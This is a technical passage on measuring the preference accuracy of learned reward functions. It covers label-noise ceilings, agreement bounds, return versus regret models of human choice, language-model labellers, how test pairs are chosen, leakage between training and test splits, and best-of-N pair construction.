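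Suppose the labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model, half the pairs have a gap in returns of 0.5, and the other half have a gap of 2. The labellers choose the better trajectory 62% of the time on the close pairs and 88% of the time on the others. Even the true reward, which ranks every pair correctly, would therefore score only 75%, and this is the ceiling for any reward function. The cross-entropy loss has a similar limit, since the true reward's average loss on these pairs is 0.51, not zero.

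The ceiling limits expected accuracy, so a score can exceed it by luck. On 100 pairs like these, the true reward's score has a standard error of about 4 points, so 80% wouldn't be surprising. On 10,000 pairs, the standard error is 0.4 points, and a score of 80% would suggest that something is wrong with the test. The ceiling also depends on the pairs. If every gap were 5 or more, the ceiling would be above 99%, but mediocre rewards might also score close to 100% on such easy pairs.

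### Why agreement between labellers is not the ceiling

Researchers rarely know $p$ for each pair, but they can measure how often two labellers agree. In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) use simulations to refute what they describe as a common claim, that this agreement rate is the ceiling on a model's performance. Their models could exceed the agreement between annotators, especially when the annotators were noisy and differed in how they classified things.

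The best predictor can score higher than the rate at which two labellers agree, because its score is lowered by noise in one labeller's answers, while their agreement is lowered by noise in both. If each labeller independently gives the more common answer 75% of the time, two labellers agree with probability 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%. A predictor that always gives the more common answer scores 75%.

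*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) provides a formula that yields general bounds. Suppose the two possible answers are coded as +1 and −1, and let $\mu$ be the average answer on a pair. Two independent labellers disagree with probability $(1-\mu^2)/2$ and agree with probability $(1+\mu^2)/2$. The best predictor is right with probability $(1+|\mu|)/2$. Let $a$ be the agreement averaged over all pairs.

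1. The average of $\mu^2$ over the pairs is $2a-1$.
2. Since $|\mu|$ is never above 1, it is at least as large as $\mu^2$. The average of $|\mu|$ is therefore at least $2a-1$, which puts the ceiling at $a$ or higher.
3. The average of $|\mu|$ can't exceed the square root of the average of $\mu^2$, which gives the upper bound.

$$a \;\le\; \text{ceiling} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

An agreement of 73% therefore allows a ceiling anywhere from 73% to 84%. Both extremes are possible:

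| Test set | Agreement | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| On every pair, 84% of labels give the same answer | 73% | 84% |
| Labellers are unanimous on 46% of pairs and flip coins on the rest | 73% | 73% |
| The Bradley-Terry example above | 66% | 75% |

Collecting a third label for each pair doesn't narrow the range, because the chance that three labellers all agree is $(3a-1)/2$, which is 59.5% in both of the first two rows. A fourth label helps only a little. Four labellers would all agree on 50% of the pairs in the first row and 53% in the second, so it would take more than a thousand pairs with four labels each to tell the two cases apart with any confidence. The score of a good learned reward is often more useful. If a predictor reaches 80% on a large held-out test, the ceiling can't be much below 80%.

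The average share of votes that went to the majority is another misleading substitute. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' choices between AI-generated graphics, has five raters per pair and uses this average, 74.1%, as one of its ceilings. But five raters choosing at random would produce an average majority share of 69%, even though nobody could predict their answers more than half the time. The 74.1% figure is therefore probably too high as a limit on predicting one more rater's answer. It may be too low as a limit on predicting the panel's majority vote, because majority votes are more predictable than single answers. If each rater gives the more common answer 75% of the time, the majority of five raters does so 90% of the time.

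### What the bounds assume

The bounds assume that labellers answer independently and come from one population. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) formalizes this assumption for systems that predict people's preferences. In its model, each label comes from a randomly chosen person who has their own probability of preferring each option, and averaging these probabilities over the population gives the pair's overall preference probability.

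Averaging in this way hides the difference between people who are unsure and people who disagree. Suppose everyone flips a coin on one pair, while on a second pair, half the population always chooses $A$ and the other half always chooses $B$. A predictor that doesn't know who is answering can't exceed 50% accuracy on either pair. On the second pair, though, a reward function fitted to one person could match that person every time. Asking people the same question twice distinguishes the two cases. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* proves that the gap between how often two people disagree and how often one person disagrees with themselves is exactly the disagreement due to lasting differences between people. That gap is zero on the first pair and 50 percentage points on the second.

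If one person supplies both the training and the test labels, the ceiling depends on how often that person repeats an answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared chatbot answers, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The bounds then give a ceiling between 68% and 80%, although 75 comparisons is a small sample and some people may have remembered their choices. The researchers then tested models only on pairs in which participants had rated one answer "much better", because the "slightly better" choices were too inconsistent. This raises the ceiling but leaves out the harder cases. Self-agreement on trajectories shown as short video clips could also be higher or lower than on chatbot answers.

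The lower bound can fail if the labellers aren't independent. Suppose two labellers favour whichever clip is on the left, and both see each pair in the same arrangement. They will often agree because of clip position, which isn't an input to the reward function. The ceiling for the reward function could then be below their agreement rate. Randomising the arrangement separately for each labeller prevents this.

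### Agreement and accuracy on human trajectory labels

*CHOP* (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2026) collected more than a million human comparisons of robot paths. The researchers drew four possible paths on each of 187,920 camera views recorded by a moving robot. Annotators compared the paths two at a time and picked the safer or more appropriate one, considering obstacles, nearby people and progress towards the goal. Eight annotators took part, with two working independently on each scene, and the two agreed 79.3% of the time.

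The researchers fitted a reward function to these choices using the Bradley-Terry loss. On recordings not used for training or tuning, it matched the human choice 83.0% of the time. It can score above the 79.3% agreement rate because that rate allows a ceiling of up to 88%. The ceiling is therefore probably between 83% and 88%, which would leave little room for a better reward function.

That range is only rough, because the annotators had more than two answers to choose from. Seneviratne and colleagues also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.72. Kappa adjusts agreement for chance:

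$$\kappa = \frac{a-e}{1-e}$$

where $e$ is the agreement expected if both annotators answered at random with their usual frequencies. An agreement of 79.3% and a kappa of 0.72 imply that $e$ is about 26%. With two equally common answers it would be 50%, so the agreement figure probably covers all four options, including "both bad" and "no preference". The accuracy test leaves out comparisons with those two answers. Agreement on the remaining comparisons could well be higher than 79.3%, and the ceiling could then be above 88%.

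The same reward function scored 87.7% on validation pairs and 83.0% on the held-out recordings. The researchers had used the validation pairs to choose the design and the stopping point, which probably explains some of the gap. The held-out recordings may also have shown less familiar scenes. Either way, the held-out score is the one to compare with the ceiling.

Agreement can be higher on other kinds of trajectory. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) is a benchmark built from records of language-model agents carrying out tasks with software tools. Two people independently judged a sample of its pairs, and their kappa ranged from 0.71 to 0.86 depending on the type of task. If both answers were equally common, this would correspond to agreement of 86% to 93%. The ceiling would then be 86% to 92% for the least consistent type of task and 93% to 96% for the most consistent. However, language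 models supplied the original labels, and the benchmark kept only pairs on which a second automatic check gave the same answer as the first. Such filtering tends to remove the pairs that people would disagree about.

### What scripted labels can show

A scripted labeller without noise always gives the same answer to the same pair, so $p$ is 1, the ceiling is 100%, and any shortfall comes from the learned reward. The main experiments in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) use this kind of labeller. The paper tests crowd-sourced human labels only in an appendix, where it suggests that differing preferences among the labellers may make the labels hard to fit.

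Researchers can also add errors to the labels deliberately. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) uses a program that simulates several users with different preferences, then adds errors using the scheme from Lee and colleagues' *B-Pref* benchmark. With artificial errors, the ceiling on the score is known exactly. If a labeller gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, the ceiling is 90%, and a learned reward that ranks 95% of pairs correctly will score 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 86%. Errors lower the ceiling only when they are in the test labels. A reward trained on noisy labels and tested on clean ones still has a ceiling of 100%, so researchers who add noise should report which labels they added it to.

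Scores on scripted and human labels are therefore not directly comparable. Suppose one reward function scores 90% on noiseless scripted labels and another scores 80% on human labels, where $p$ is 84% for every pair. The second function predicts the more common answer on 94% of its pairs, so it is arguably the better predictor despite its lower score.

Scripted labellers and people can also disagree on a large share of pairs. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) compared a human annotator's choices on 1,000 pairs of drone flights with the choices implied by a hand-designed reward function. The annotator called 76 pairs ties, and the two agreed on only 60.7% of the rest. A scripted labeller using that reward function would therefore have contradicted the annotator on about four in ten of those pairs. Some of the disagreements may have been the annotator's mistakes, but a drone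 trained on the human labels learned to fly the loop in both simulation and reality, so the labels contained useful information that the hand-designed reward function lacked.

*Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a similar result with five volunteers, who could see each segment's return above the clip. In some comparisons, most of them still chose the segment with the lower return, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy or indirect. Random error is unlikely to explain a majority choosing against the return, so a noisy scripted labeller, whose mistakes are random, can't reproduce this pattern.

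### Return and segment regret

The Bradley-Terry formula used so far assumes that people compare returns, with some noise. If they compare something else, the formula will mispredict their choices even when it uses the true reward function. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people judge a segment by how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. This shortfall, which the paper calls regret, is a property of a single segment, unlike the regret in the previous section.

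Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest return that an agent could still collect starting from state $s$. When every action has a certain outcome, the regret of a segment $\sigma$ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big[G(\sigma) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big]$$

The term in square brackets is the reward collected so far plus the most reward that could still follow. A segment with no mistakes has a regret of zero. The probability of choosing $A$ over $B$ is the logistic function of $\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A)$.

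The two rules can give opposite answers. In an invented example, a delivery van is six moves from its destination. Each move subtracts 1 from the return, a coin adds 1, and reaching the destination adds 50, so the best possible return is 50 − 6 = 44. Path A makes three moves straight towards the destination. Path B makes two moves away and one back, picks up a coin, and ends seven moves from the destination. No other coins are within easy reach.

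| | Return of the segment | Best return from its end | Sum | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | −3 | 47 | 44 | 0 |
| Path B | −3 + 1 = −2 | 43 | 41 | 3 |

Path B's return is higher by 1, so a labeller who compares returns would choose B 73% of the time. Path A's regret is lower by 3, so a labeller who compares regret would choose A 95% of the time. Most people who understand the task would probably choose A.

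Knox and colleagues give a more dramatic example with two segments, each showing a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is speeding towards the wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the second, the car avoids a serious crash and is only scraped. The first segment has the higher return because nothing bad has happened in it, but the second has the lower regret.

If people compare regret, the label ceiling for the two paths is 95%. But if a researcher uses the true reward function to compare the paths by return, B ranks higher, which matches only 5% of labels. The score is low because the researcher has assumed the wrong rule for how people choose, so asking more people would not help.

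A learned reward function can avoid this error by differing from the true reward. Suppose it subtracts 2 for each move away from the destination, gives 0 for each move towards it, and adds 1 for a coin. Path A then has a learned return of 0 and path B has −2 − 2 + 1 = −3, which exactly matches the difference in regret. The function predicts people's choices as well as any function can, but its reward for each move includes the value of future progress. It would work for this destination and probably fail for another, whereas the true reward would still apply. High accuracy on pairs from the original task wouldn't show whether a learned function has this problem.

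Something like this seems to have happened in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, where the learned rewards reflected rewards that came later, as Marklund and Van Roy (2024) point out in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*. They also criticize the regret rule because it requires people to be right about what will happen next. Suppose a person wants a robot to reach treasure on the right and wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right. The person may then prefer a step to the left. A learner that assumes the person's beliefs are correct will infer that something valuable is on the left.

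Marklund and Van Roy propose adding the person's estimate of the future to the segment's return, and learning that estimate separately from the reward. In the treasure example, the mistaken belief then affects only the estimate, and the reward stays correct. They prove that this works for a broad class of preferences, provided that people prefer one segment to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following from it.

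### Testing the two rules on people

Knox and colleagues tested the rules with workers on Mechanical Turk. They taught each worker a delivery task on a 10 × 10 grid, with rewards expressed in dollars. The van gained $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. The grid also had coins and roadblocks. Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move segments. The researchers excluded 58 of the 143 workers for doing badly on a comprehension test and another 35 for preferring, at least once, hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The remaining 50 workers provided 1,812 preferences.

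Since the researchers knew the true reward, they could calculate how well each rule predicted the answers. They set the reward scale separately for each rule and tested the rule on answers not used to set the scale. The last column converts the average loss into a typical probability for the worker's actual answer.

| Rule | Average loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.693 | 50% |
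| Return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Start value, return and end value with separate weights | 0.548 | 58% |

Regret predicted the choices better than return, but both rules left a lot unexplained. For the last row, the researchers fitted a weight to each part of the regret formula. The value of the segment's end state mattered almost as much as its return, and the value of its start state about half as much. People therefore considered where a segment led, but gave less weight to where it began than the regret rule assumes. Adding a constant chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues did, did not change the fit.

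The advantage would probably be smaller on ordinary data. The researchers deliberately chose many pairs on which return and regret disagree. This helps show which rule people follow, but the two rules would agree more often on randomly chosen pairs. The workers had also passed a test on a simple task with an obvious goal. The regret rule assumes that people recognise good behaviour, which is less likely in tasks they don't understand well.

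The choice of rule also affected the rewards the researchers learned from these preferences. The regret rule led to near-optimal driving more often when the training set had about 20 to 90 preferences, and both rules always did with about 180 or more. But the return rule did so only because the researchers had added pairs in which one segment ended earlier than the other. Without those pairs, it was impossible to tell from the data whether an extra move was good or bad, and the learned driving was worse than random.

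### Leading people to follow the assumed rule

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025, revised in 2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to change how people choose, rather than taking the usual approach of improving a poor model of their choices. They used the same delivery task and compared people who received some form of guidance with a control group. The percentages show how often the true reward, combined with the rule in the second column, predicted people's choices.

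| Guidance | Rule | Control group | Guided group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the return of each segment | Return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Saw the regret of each segment | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Learned to judge by return | Return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Learned to judge by regret | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Learned to judge by return, then did a different task | Return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Learned to judge by regret, then did a different task | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
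| Answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

In the first experiment's control group, a reward function that was correct by construction predicted people's choices no better than a coin flip when the researchers scored it by return. Ties may partly explain this, because three-move segments often have equal returns. That experiment also used Knox and colleagues' method for selecting pairs, which favours pairs where the rules disagree. But the later experiments used random moves, and the return rule still reached only 54% to 60% in their control groups, compared with 69% to 73% for regret.

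Showing people the numbers had a large effect, but it is possible only when the researcher already knows the reward. Training doesn't require that knowledge and had a similar effect on the same task. Only the training on return carried over to a new task, which had a spaceship in place of the van. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second task tired people out, and participants trained on regret did report more difficulty concentrating. Changing the question takes the least effort, and it had a moderate effect for return and none for regret. The first experiment had about 40 people per group and the others only nine or ten, so small differences in the table are unreliable.

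More predictable labels did not always produce a better reward. When the researchers fitted a reward to the answers of people trained to judge by return, the resulting driving was often poor. They attribute this to the random moves used to create the segments, which produced too few pairs in which one segment ended early. Adding 50 such pairs, labelled by a program, improved the results.

Leading people in this way may also change what the labels measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say their guidance influences only how people express their preferences and does not change the underlying reward. They could check this to some extent because they had taught everyone the reward. They also considered whether the guidance had helped people understand the task better. If it had, one group's answers should have been the most predictable under both rules, and they weren't.

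In real use there is no known reward to check against. People who have learned to pick the path with the higher score so far may do so even when the other path seems better to them, and the researcher will see only that accuracy has gone up. The paper's survey suggests that this happened. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people trained on return rated their agreement with the rule at 4.2 on average, while those trained on regret rated theirs at 6.3. The objection is therefore much stronger for return. Training people on regret mostly seems to help them apply a standard they already accept more consistently, whereas training them on return partly replaces their judgement with a calculation, which the reward function then learns to predict.

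### A language model as the labeller

Some researchers replace the human labeller with an AI model, which is cheaper and can label as many pairs as needed. *MAPL* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used the language model GPT-5-mini to compare the movements of a simulated four-legged robot from written records of its states, without video. The researchers checked the model's answers on 100 pairs of trajectories against an expert-written reward function.

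| Method | Overall | Velocity | Stability | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt asking for an overall ranking | 63% | | | |
| LAPP, an earlier method with a hand-designed prompt | 68% | | | |
| One prompt asking for a ranking on each objective | | 67% | 67% | 98% |
| A separate prompt for each objective, with repeated queries | | 88% | 76% | 98% |

Separate prompts helped most with velocity, where accuracy rose from 67% to 88%. With only 100 pairs, the smaller differences, such as the one between 63% and 68%, could easily be due to chance.

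The 63% for overall rankings isn't directly comparable with the figures for single objectives. To get the overall ranking right, the model would have to give speed, stability and smoothness the same relative weights as the expert's formula, which combines ten terms. It could rank trajectories perfectly on every objective and still get many overall rankings wrong. MAPL avoids this problem because it uses the model only to compare trajectories on single objectives, and the researchers set the weights by hand. None of the figures measures how well the model agrees with people, because the expert's formula only approximates what people want.

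Querying the labeller several times and taking the majority vote can remove random mistakes but not consistent ones. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on flat ground, robots trained with one query per ranking eventually performed almost as well as those trained with several, so random mistakes seem to have done little lasting harm. Consistent mistakes are harder to detect with preference accuracy. A labeller that makes the same mistake every time is perfectly predictable, so the label ceiling is 100%. If the same language model labels both the training and the test pairs, a learned reward can score close to 100% by copying the language model's mistakes, even if that model's velocity rankings match the expert's only 88% of the time.

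## How the choice of trajectory pairs changes the result

Accuracy is an average over the pairs in a test, so it depends on the test distribution, which is the rule the researcher uses to draw them. Pukdee and colleagues define accuracy on a distribution $Q$ as the probability that the learned reward orders two outcomes drawn at random from $Q$ the same way the true reward does. The same reward function can therefore have a different accuracy for each $Q$.

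Suppose reward function A correctly ranks 99% of easy pairs, where one trajectory is much better than the other, but only 60% of close pairs. If 90% of the test pairs are easy and the rest are close, its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 60% = 95.1%. If only 10% are easy, its accuracy is 63.9%. The table also includes a second reward function and a rule that always picks the shorter trajectory.

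| | Easy pairs | Close pairs | Test with 90% easy pairs | Test with 10% easy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 99% | 60% | 95.1% | 63.9% |
| Reward B | 97% | 75% | 94.8% | 77.2% |
| Pick the shorter trajectory | 98% | 50% | 93.2% | 54.8% |

A beats B by 0.3 points on the first test and loses by 13.3 points on the second. Which test is more relevant depends on how the reward will be used. An agent that has just started training mostly needs to learn that crashing is worse than not crashing, while a skilled agent needs a reward that can distinguish between two decent drives.

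### Where the trajectories come from

The easiest trajectories to collect come from an agent that acts at random. In most tasks nearly all of them fail, and in similar ways, so the test consists largely of ties and close pairs between bad trajectories. With so few successes in the test, a reward function could do well without distinguishing success from failure.

Another way to get labelled pairs with little effort is to add random actions to an expert's demonstration. More noise usually means worse behaviour, so the amount of noise can supply the labels. But noise is easy to see, so a reward that only penalises jerky movement would score well even if it rated smooth failures as highly as smooth successes. Some robotics researchers instead edit recordings of successes, for example by playing part of one backwards so that the robot seems to undo its work. This can be useful in training. *Robometer*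 (2026), which presents a reward model for robots, removed one type of training pair at a time and found that removing the rewound recordings lowered performance on outside benchmarks the most. However, Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, object that edited successes don't cover the plausible failures that robots actually make, which is a good reason not to test on edited successes alone.

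Many tests pair successes with failures. *Event2Reward* (2026) reports one on 139 simulated robot attempts at ten tasks, 46 successful and 93 failed. Pairing every success with every failure at the same task gives 433 pairs. The model picked the success in 96.3% of them. Averaging the ten tasks equally gives 95.0%, and averaging only the four tasks that the researchers later used for reinforcement learning gives 98.3%. These figures differ because the tasks contribute very different numbers of pairs. One task had 4 successes and 31 failures, which make 124 pairs, while the task with the lowest accuracy (70%) had only 10 pairs. (The model compares videos through a separate output, so none of these figures directly measures the reward it gives an agent.)

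A test like this never compares two failures, but an agent that hasn't succeeded yet needs a reward that shows which of its failures came closer. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues therefore had people give partial credit to each of 250 robot attempts, and they check how well a reward ranks all the attempts at a task as well as whether it can detect success. However, *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (2026) warns that measures based on intermediate progress are less valid when the chosen subgoals don't match what people want.

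In simulations, researchers often save an agent at several stages of its training and compare the trajectories from those stages. If the agent trained on the true reward, the trajectories already depend on the reward that the learned function is meant to recover. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) points out that two rival methods in its experiments had this advantage and its own method did not. Trajectories collected this way are also unlikely to include the strange behaviour an agent might discover while exploiting a faulty reward.

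Trajectories from the agent training on the learned reward are more relevant, but they change as it learns. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses this problem for language models. If no reward in the chosen class fits perfectly, the one that best fits the old behaviour generally isn't the best fit to the new behaviour, even with unlimited data. A score measured before the agent trains may therefore not apply afterwards. The pairs can also become harder to rank, because a skilled agent's attempts tend to resemble each other. Bewley and colleagues added each new flight of a simulated aircraft to their comparisons and found that the share of misranked pairs tended to rise as the collection grew. The reward had been fitted to those pairs, so the rise might have been larger on new ones.

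Finally, some researchers ask people about the pairs on which the learned reward is least certain. A common method is to train several copies of the reward and choose the pairs on which their predictions disagree most. Testing on held-out pairs chosen this way gives a lower score than testing on ordinary pairs. It also biases comparisons against the reward used to select the pairs, because they are hard for that reward but may be no harder than usual for the other. If the researcher knows how likely each pair was to be selected, weighting can correct the bias. For example, a pair with three times the usual chance of selection should count a third as much.

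### Detecting a saturated test

A test is saturated when it is so easy that good and mediocre rewards both score near 100%. The easier test in the table above is nearly saturated. Reward A scores 95.1% on it, only slightly more than the 93.2% from picking the shorter trajectory.

Trajectory length often predicts preferences well because of how episodes end. If a robot's attempt stops as soon as it succeeds and otherwise runs until a time limit, every success is shorter than every failure. In pole balancing, by contrast, longer episodes are better. Other simple baselines include the total distance moved and whether the robot touched the object. Researchers should use the training pairs to choose each baseline's direction (for length, whether shorter or longer is better), then measure its accuracy on the test pairs. If length predicts preferences well, one way to remove its effect is to compare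 only trajectories of equal length.

Learned rewards sometimes rely on such cues. In an example from Thiruvenkadam and colleagues, a person gave a failed attempt to pour out a cup a credit of 0.4, but the standard Robometer model's progress estimate rose to 0.77 because the cup was moving. In a cup-stacking task, the same model estimated progress at about 0.5 before the robot had moved any cup, apparently because some cups were already stacked. A test in which every success involves more cup movement than every failure would not reveal the first mistake.

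Reporting accuracy separately for different gaps in true return also shows where accuracy has saturated. Accuracy should rise with the gap because reversing the order takes a larger error. If the true returns differ by 2, the learned reward must get that difference wrong by at least 2 to reverse the order, while an error of 0.1 can be enough if they differ by 0.1. Pukdee and colleagues therefore examined the 10% and 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps in an experiment comparing two true rewards with the same ordering, one of which had evenly spaced scores. The evenly spaced reward was easier to learn, and its advantage was largest on those pairs.

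Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, prove a related result about choosing the best action in a state. With no assumption about how much better the best action is than the others, their upper limit on the loss from choosing wrongly shrinks with the cube root of the learned reward's squared error. If the best action is almost always clearly better, the limit shrinks almost in proportion to the squared error. Cutting that error by a factor of 1,000 would then lower the limit by a factor of nearly 1,000, rather than 10. An imperfect reward can therefore be good enough for clear choices but inadequate for close ones.

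With human labels, the true gap in reward between two trajectories is unknown. The gap under the learned reward is a poor substitute because it groups pairs by the model's own confidence, which may be misplaced. It is better to have several people label each pair, group the pairs by how strongly the labelers agree, and test the model on another person's answer. Label disagreement usually also lowers the highest accuracy possible on close pairs, so 60% on them can be nearly perfect.

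### Leakage between training and test pairs

Leakage means that information about the test data gets into training. This can happen in preference data even when no pair appears twice, because the same trajectory can appear in several pairs.

Suppose the true order of four trajectories, from best to worst, is A, B, C, D. A model is trained on the pairs A over B, B over C, and C over D, and the other three pairs are held out. The model ignores what happens in the trajectories and stores only a score for each one, starting at zero. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, each training pair first raises the score of its chosen trajectory by 0.5 and lowers the score of its rejected trajectory by 0.5. B and C are each chosen once and rejected once, so their changes cancel. After one update, the scores are 0.5 for A, 0 for B and C, and −0.5 for D.

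| Held-out pair | Stored scores | Model's choice | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.5 and 0 | A | Yes |
| B and D | 0 and −0.5 | B | Yes |
| A and D | 0.5 and −0.5 | A | Yes |

The model scores 100% on unseen pairs without having learned anything about what makes a trajectory good, so it could only guess how a new trajectory E would compare with the others.

Some methods store a score for each trajectory by design. Bewley and colleagues first estimate a return for each trajectory from the comparisons, then work out which situations deserve a high reward. A flexible neural network that scores single steps may identify a trajectory from incidental details, such as where an object was lying at the start, even though it has no explicit list of trajectories.

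Memorised scores can't predict the preference in every unseen pair. Training pairs that show only A over B and A over C, for example, don't determine the order of B and C. Predicting from memorised scores also depends on consistent preferences. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who prefers whichever option is better on two features out of three. That person can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so any single set of scores would get at least one of those pairs wrong.

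Splitting the data by pair usually leaves most test trajectories in the training set too. Bewley and colleagues used up to 1,000 comparisons of 200 trajectories, so each trajectory appeared in ten comparisons on average. If someone drew 1,000 pairs at random and trained on 80% of them, a given trajectory would have only about a one in 3,000 chance of being missing from the training set.

The remedy is to split the trajectories into training and test groups before forming pairs. Splitting them afterwards wastes labels. If 160 of the 200 trajectories go to training and 40 to testing, about 640 of the 1,000 random pairs fall entirely within the training group and only 40 within the test group. The other 320 pairs have one trajectory from each group, so they can't be used for a clean test. Related recordings should also stay in the same group. *Event2Reward* groups records of the same robot attempt,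 then keeps that attempt and every clip cut from it on the same side of the split.

Splitting by trajectory still leaves a lot in common between training and test. Other splits ask harder questions:

| What is new in the test | What the accuracy measures |
|---|---|
| Only the pairing | Ranking familiar trajectories in new combinations |
| Trajectories | Ranking new attempts at a familiar task |
| The agent that produced them | Ranking other agents' successes and mistakes |
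| Task | Applying what the reward learned to a different goal |
| Labeller | Predicting the choices of someone who supplied no training labels |

The *Event2Reward* test used new attempts at familiar tasks. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues also used different agents for the test. Their failure data came from one robot policy, a human operator, videos of people and a simulation, while all 250 test attempts came from two other policies. However, they used the test results to decide how much training data to use for the rewards in their robot experiments, so the test scores for those rewards are probably a little high.

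### Query-policy misalignment

The pairs that are most informative for improving a reward overall may be of little use for training the agent. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an agent that has to cross a square field to reach a goal and is trained with only eight comparisons. Choosing segments at random from the agent's whole history and choosing those on which copies of the learned reward disagreed both tended to pick segments from places where the current agent rarely went. Using only recent segments worked better.

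They built this idea into a method called QPA and compared it with PEBBLE, an established method that selected pairs by disagreement. A scripted labeller answered all the questions. The table shows average scores and standard deviations.

| Task and number of comparisons | PEBBLE | QPA | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking, 100 | 389 ± 163 | 803 ± 133 | 949 ± 22 |
| Four-legged running, 1,000 | 410 ± 114 | 496 ± 139 | 660 ± 129 |
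| Unlocking a door, 2,000 (% success) | 74 ± 38 | 80 ± 38 | 100 ± 0 |

The difference on the walking task is large, but the difference on the door task is small compared with the variation between runs. QPA also changes which experiences the agent learns from and cuts each labelled segment into many shorter ones, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of pairs. In a separate experiment that comes closer to isolating it, adding only the recent-segment rule to PEBBLE considerably improved its performance on three walking and running tasks.

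Hu and colleagues support the idea with a bound. If the learned reward is wrong by at most $\epsilon$ per step, averaged over the steps the current agent takes, the error in the agent's estimates of future return is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\alpha$ is the error from estimating future return under the learned reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an average error of 0.01 per step can add up to an error of 1. Mistakes in places the agent never goes don't enter the bound. But the bound covers only the current agent, and an improved agent may go to exactly those places.

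Later work disagrees about how to deal with this. *PB²* (2025) reports that methods which follow one agent, including QPA, can get stuck on mediocre behaviour, and proposes training several different agents so that labellers see more distinct options. *OPRIDE* (2026) chooses the questions that reveal most about the best policy, rather than about the reward. *UBP2* (2026) goes back to searching the agent's whole history, but favours pairs that are both promising and uncertain. *PAWS* (2026) instead changes the agent's training so that it learns from whole segments like the ones people compared. Research on language models also raises doubts about relying only on recent behaviour. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) finds that pairs of a model's own answers aren't always the most effective, and argues that matching the model's current behaviour may not be the main factor.

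The case for testing a learned reward function on the current agent's behaviour is stronger than the case for training only on that behaviour. A reward function can become more accurate on pairs from the agent's whole history without becoming more accurate on pairs from its current behaviour, and a single combined accuracy would hide this. Reporting the two accuracies separately would reveal the difference, whichever training method is right.

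### Pairs built from the best of several candidates

Developers of language models often generate $N$ answers to the same question and pair the best with a rejected answer, which can be the worst or a random one of the rest. The same method works for trajectories, and with $N = 2$ it is an ordinary comparison.

A larger $N$ leaves fewer close pairs. Suppose we give each candidate a percentile for its quality, with no ties. The following figures come from the distribution of the highest and lowest of $N$ random percentiles.

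| How the pair is built | Average gap in percentile points | Pairs less than 10 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Two random candidates | 33 | 19% |
| Best of 8 against a random other | 44 | 11% |
| Best of 8 against the worst | 78 | Fewer than one in a million |

A test made from the last kind of pair would contain almost no close decisions, so reward functions could easily score near the maximum. If the training pairs were built the same way, the held-out score would also not measure how the reward orders middling candidates.

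*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyses how this affects training. In the simplest version, the rejected candidate is a fresh random draw. If each candidate is rare, the paper's result implies that the learned gap between candidates at percentiles $F$ and $F'$ is about $(N-1)\log(F/F')$. For the 90th and 60th percentiles, that is 0.4 when $N = 2$ and 2.8 when $N = 8$. With the wider gap, it takes a larger error in the learned reward to reverse the ranking of the two candidates.

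The cost is that the comparisons cover less. As $N$ grows, nearly every comparison involves the best candidate, and if the rejected candidate is the worst of its own group, nearly every comparison is between the best and the worst. The researchers measure coverage by connectivity:

$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g} \frac{\text{average of } (\Delta f - \Delta g)^2 \text{ over training pairs}}{\text{average of } (\Delta f - \Delta g)^2 \text{ over test pairs}}$$

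Here $f$ and $g$ are any two candidate reward functions, and $\Delta f$ is the difference between the rewards $f$ gives the two trajectories in a pair. A value near zero means that two reward functions can almost agree on the training pairs and still disagree substantially on the test pairs. For example, if every training pair matches one of the best trajectories with one of the worst, the training pairs can't be used to distinguish between two reward functions that rank only the middle trajectories differently.

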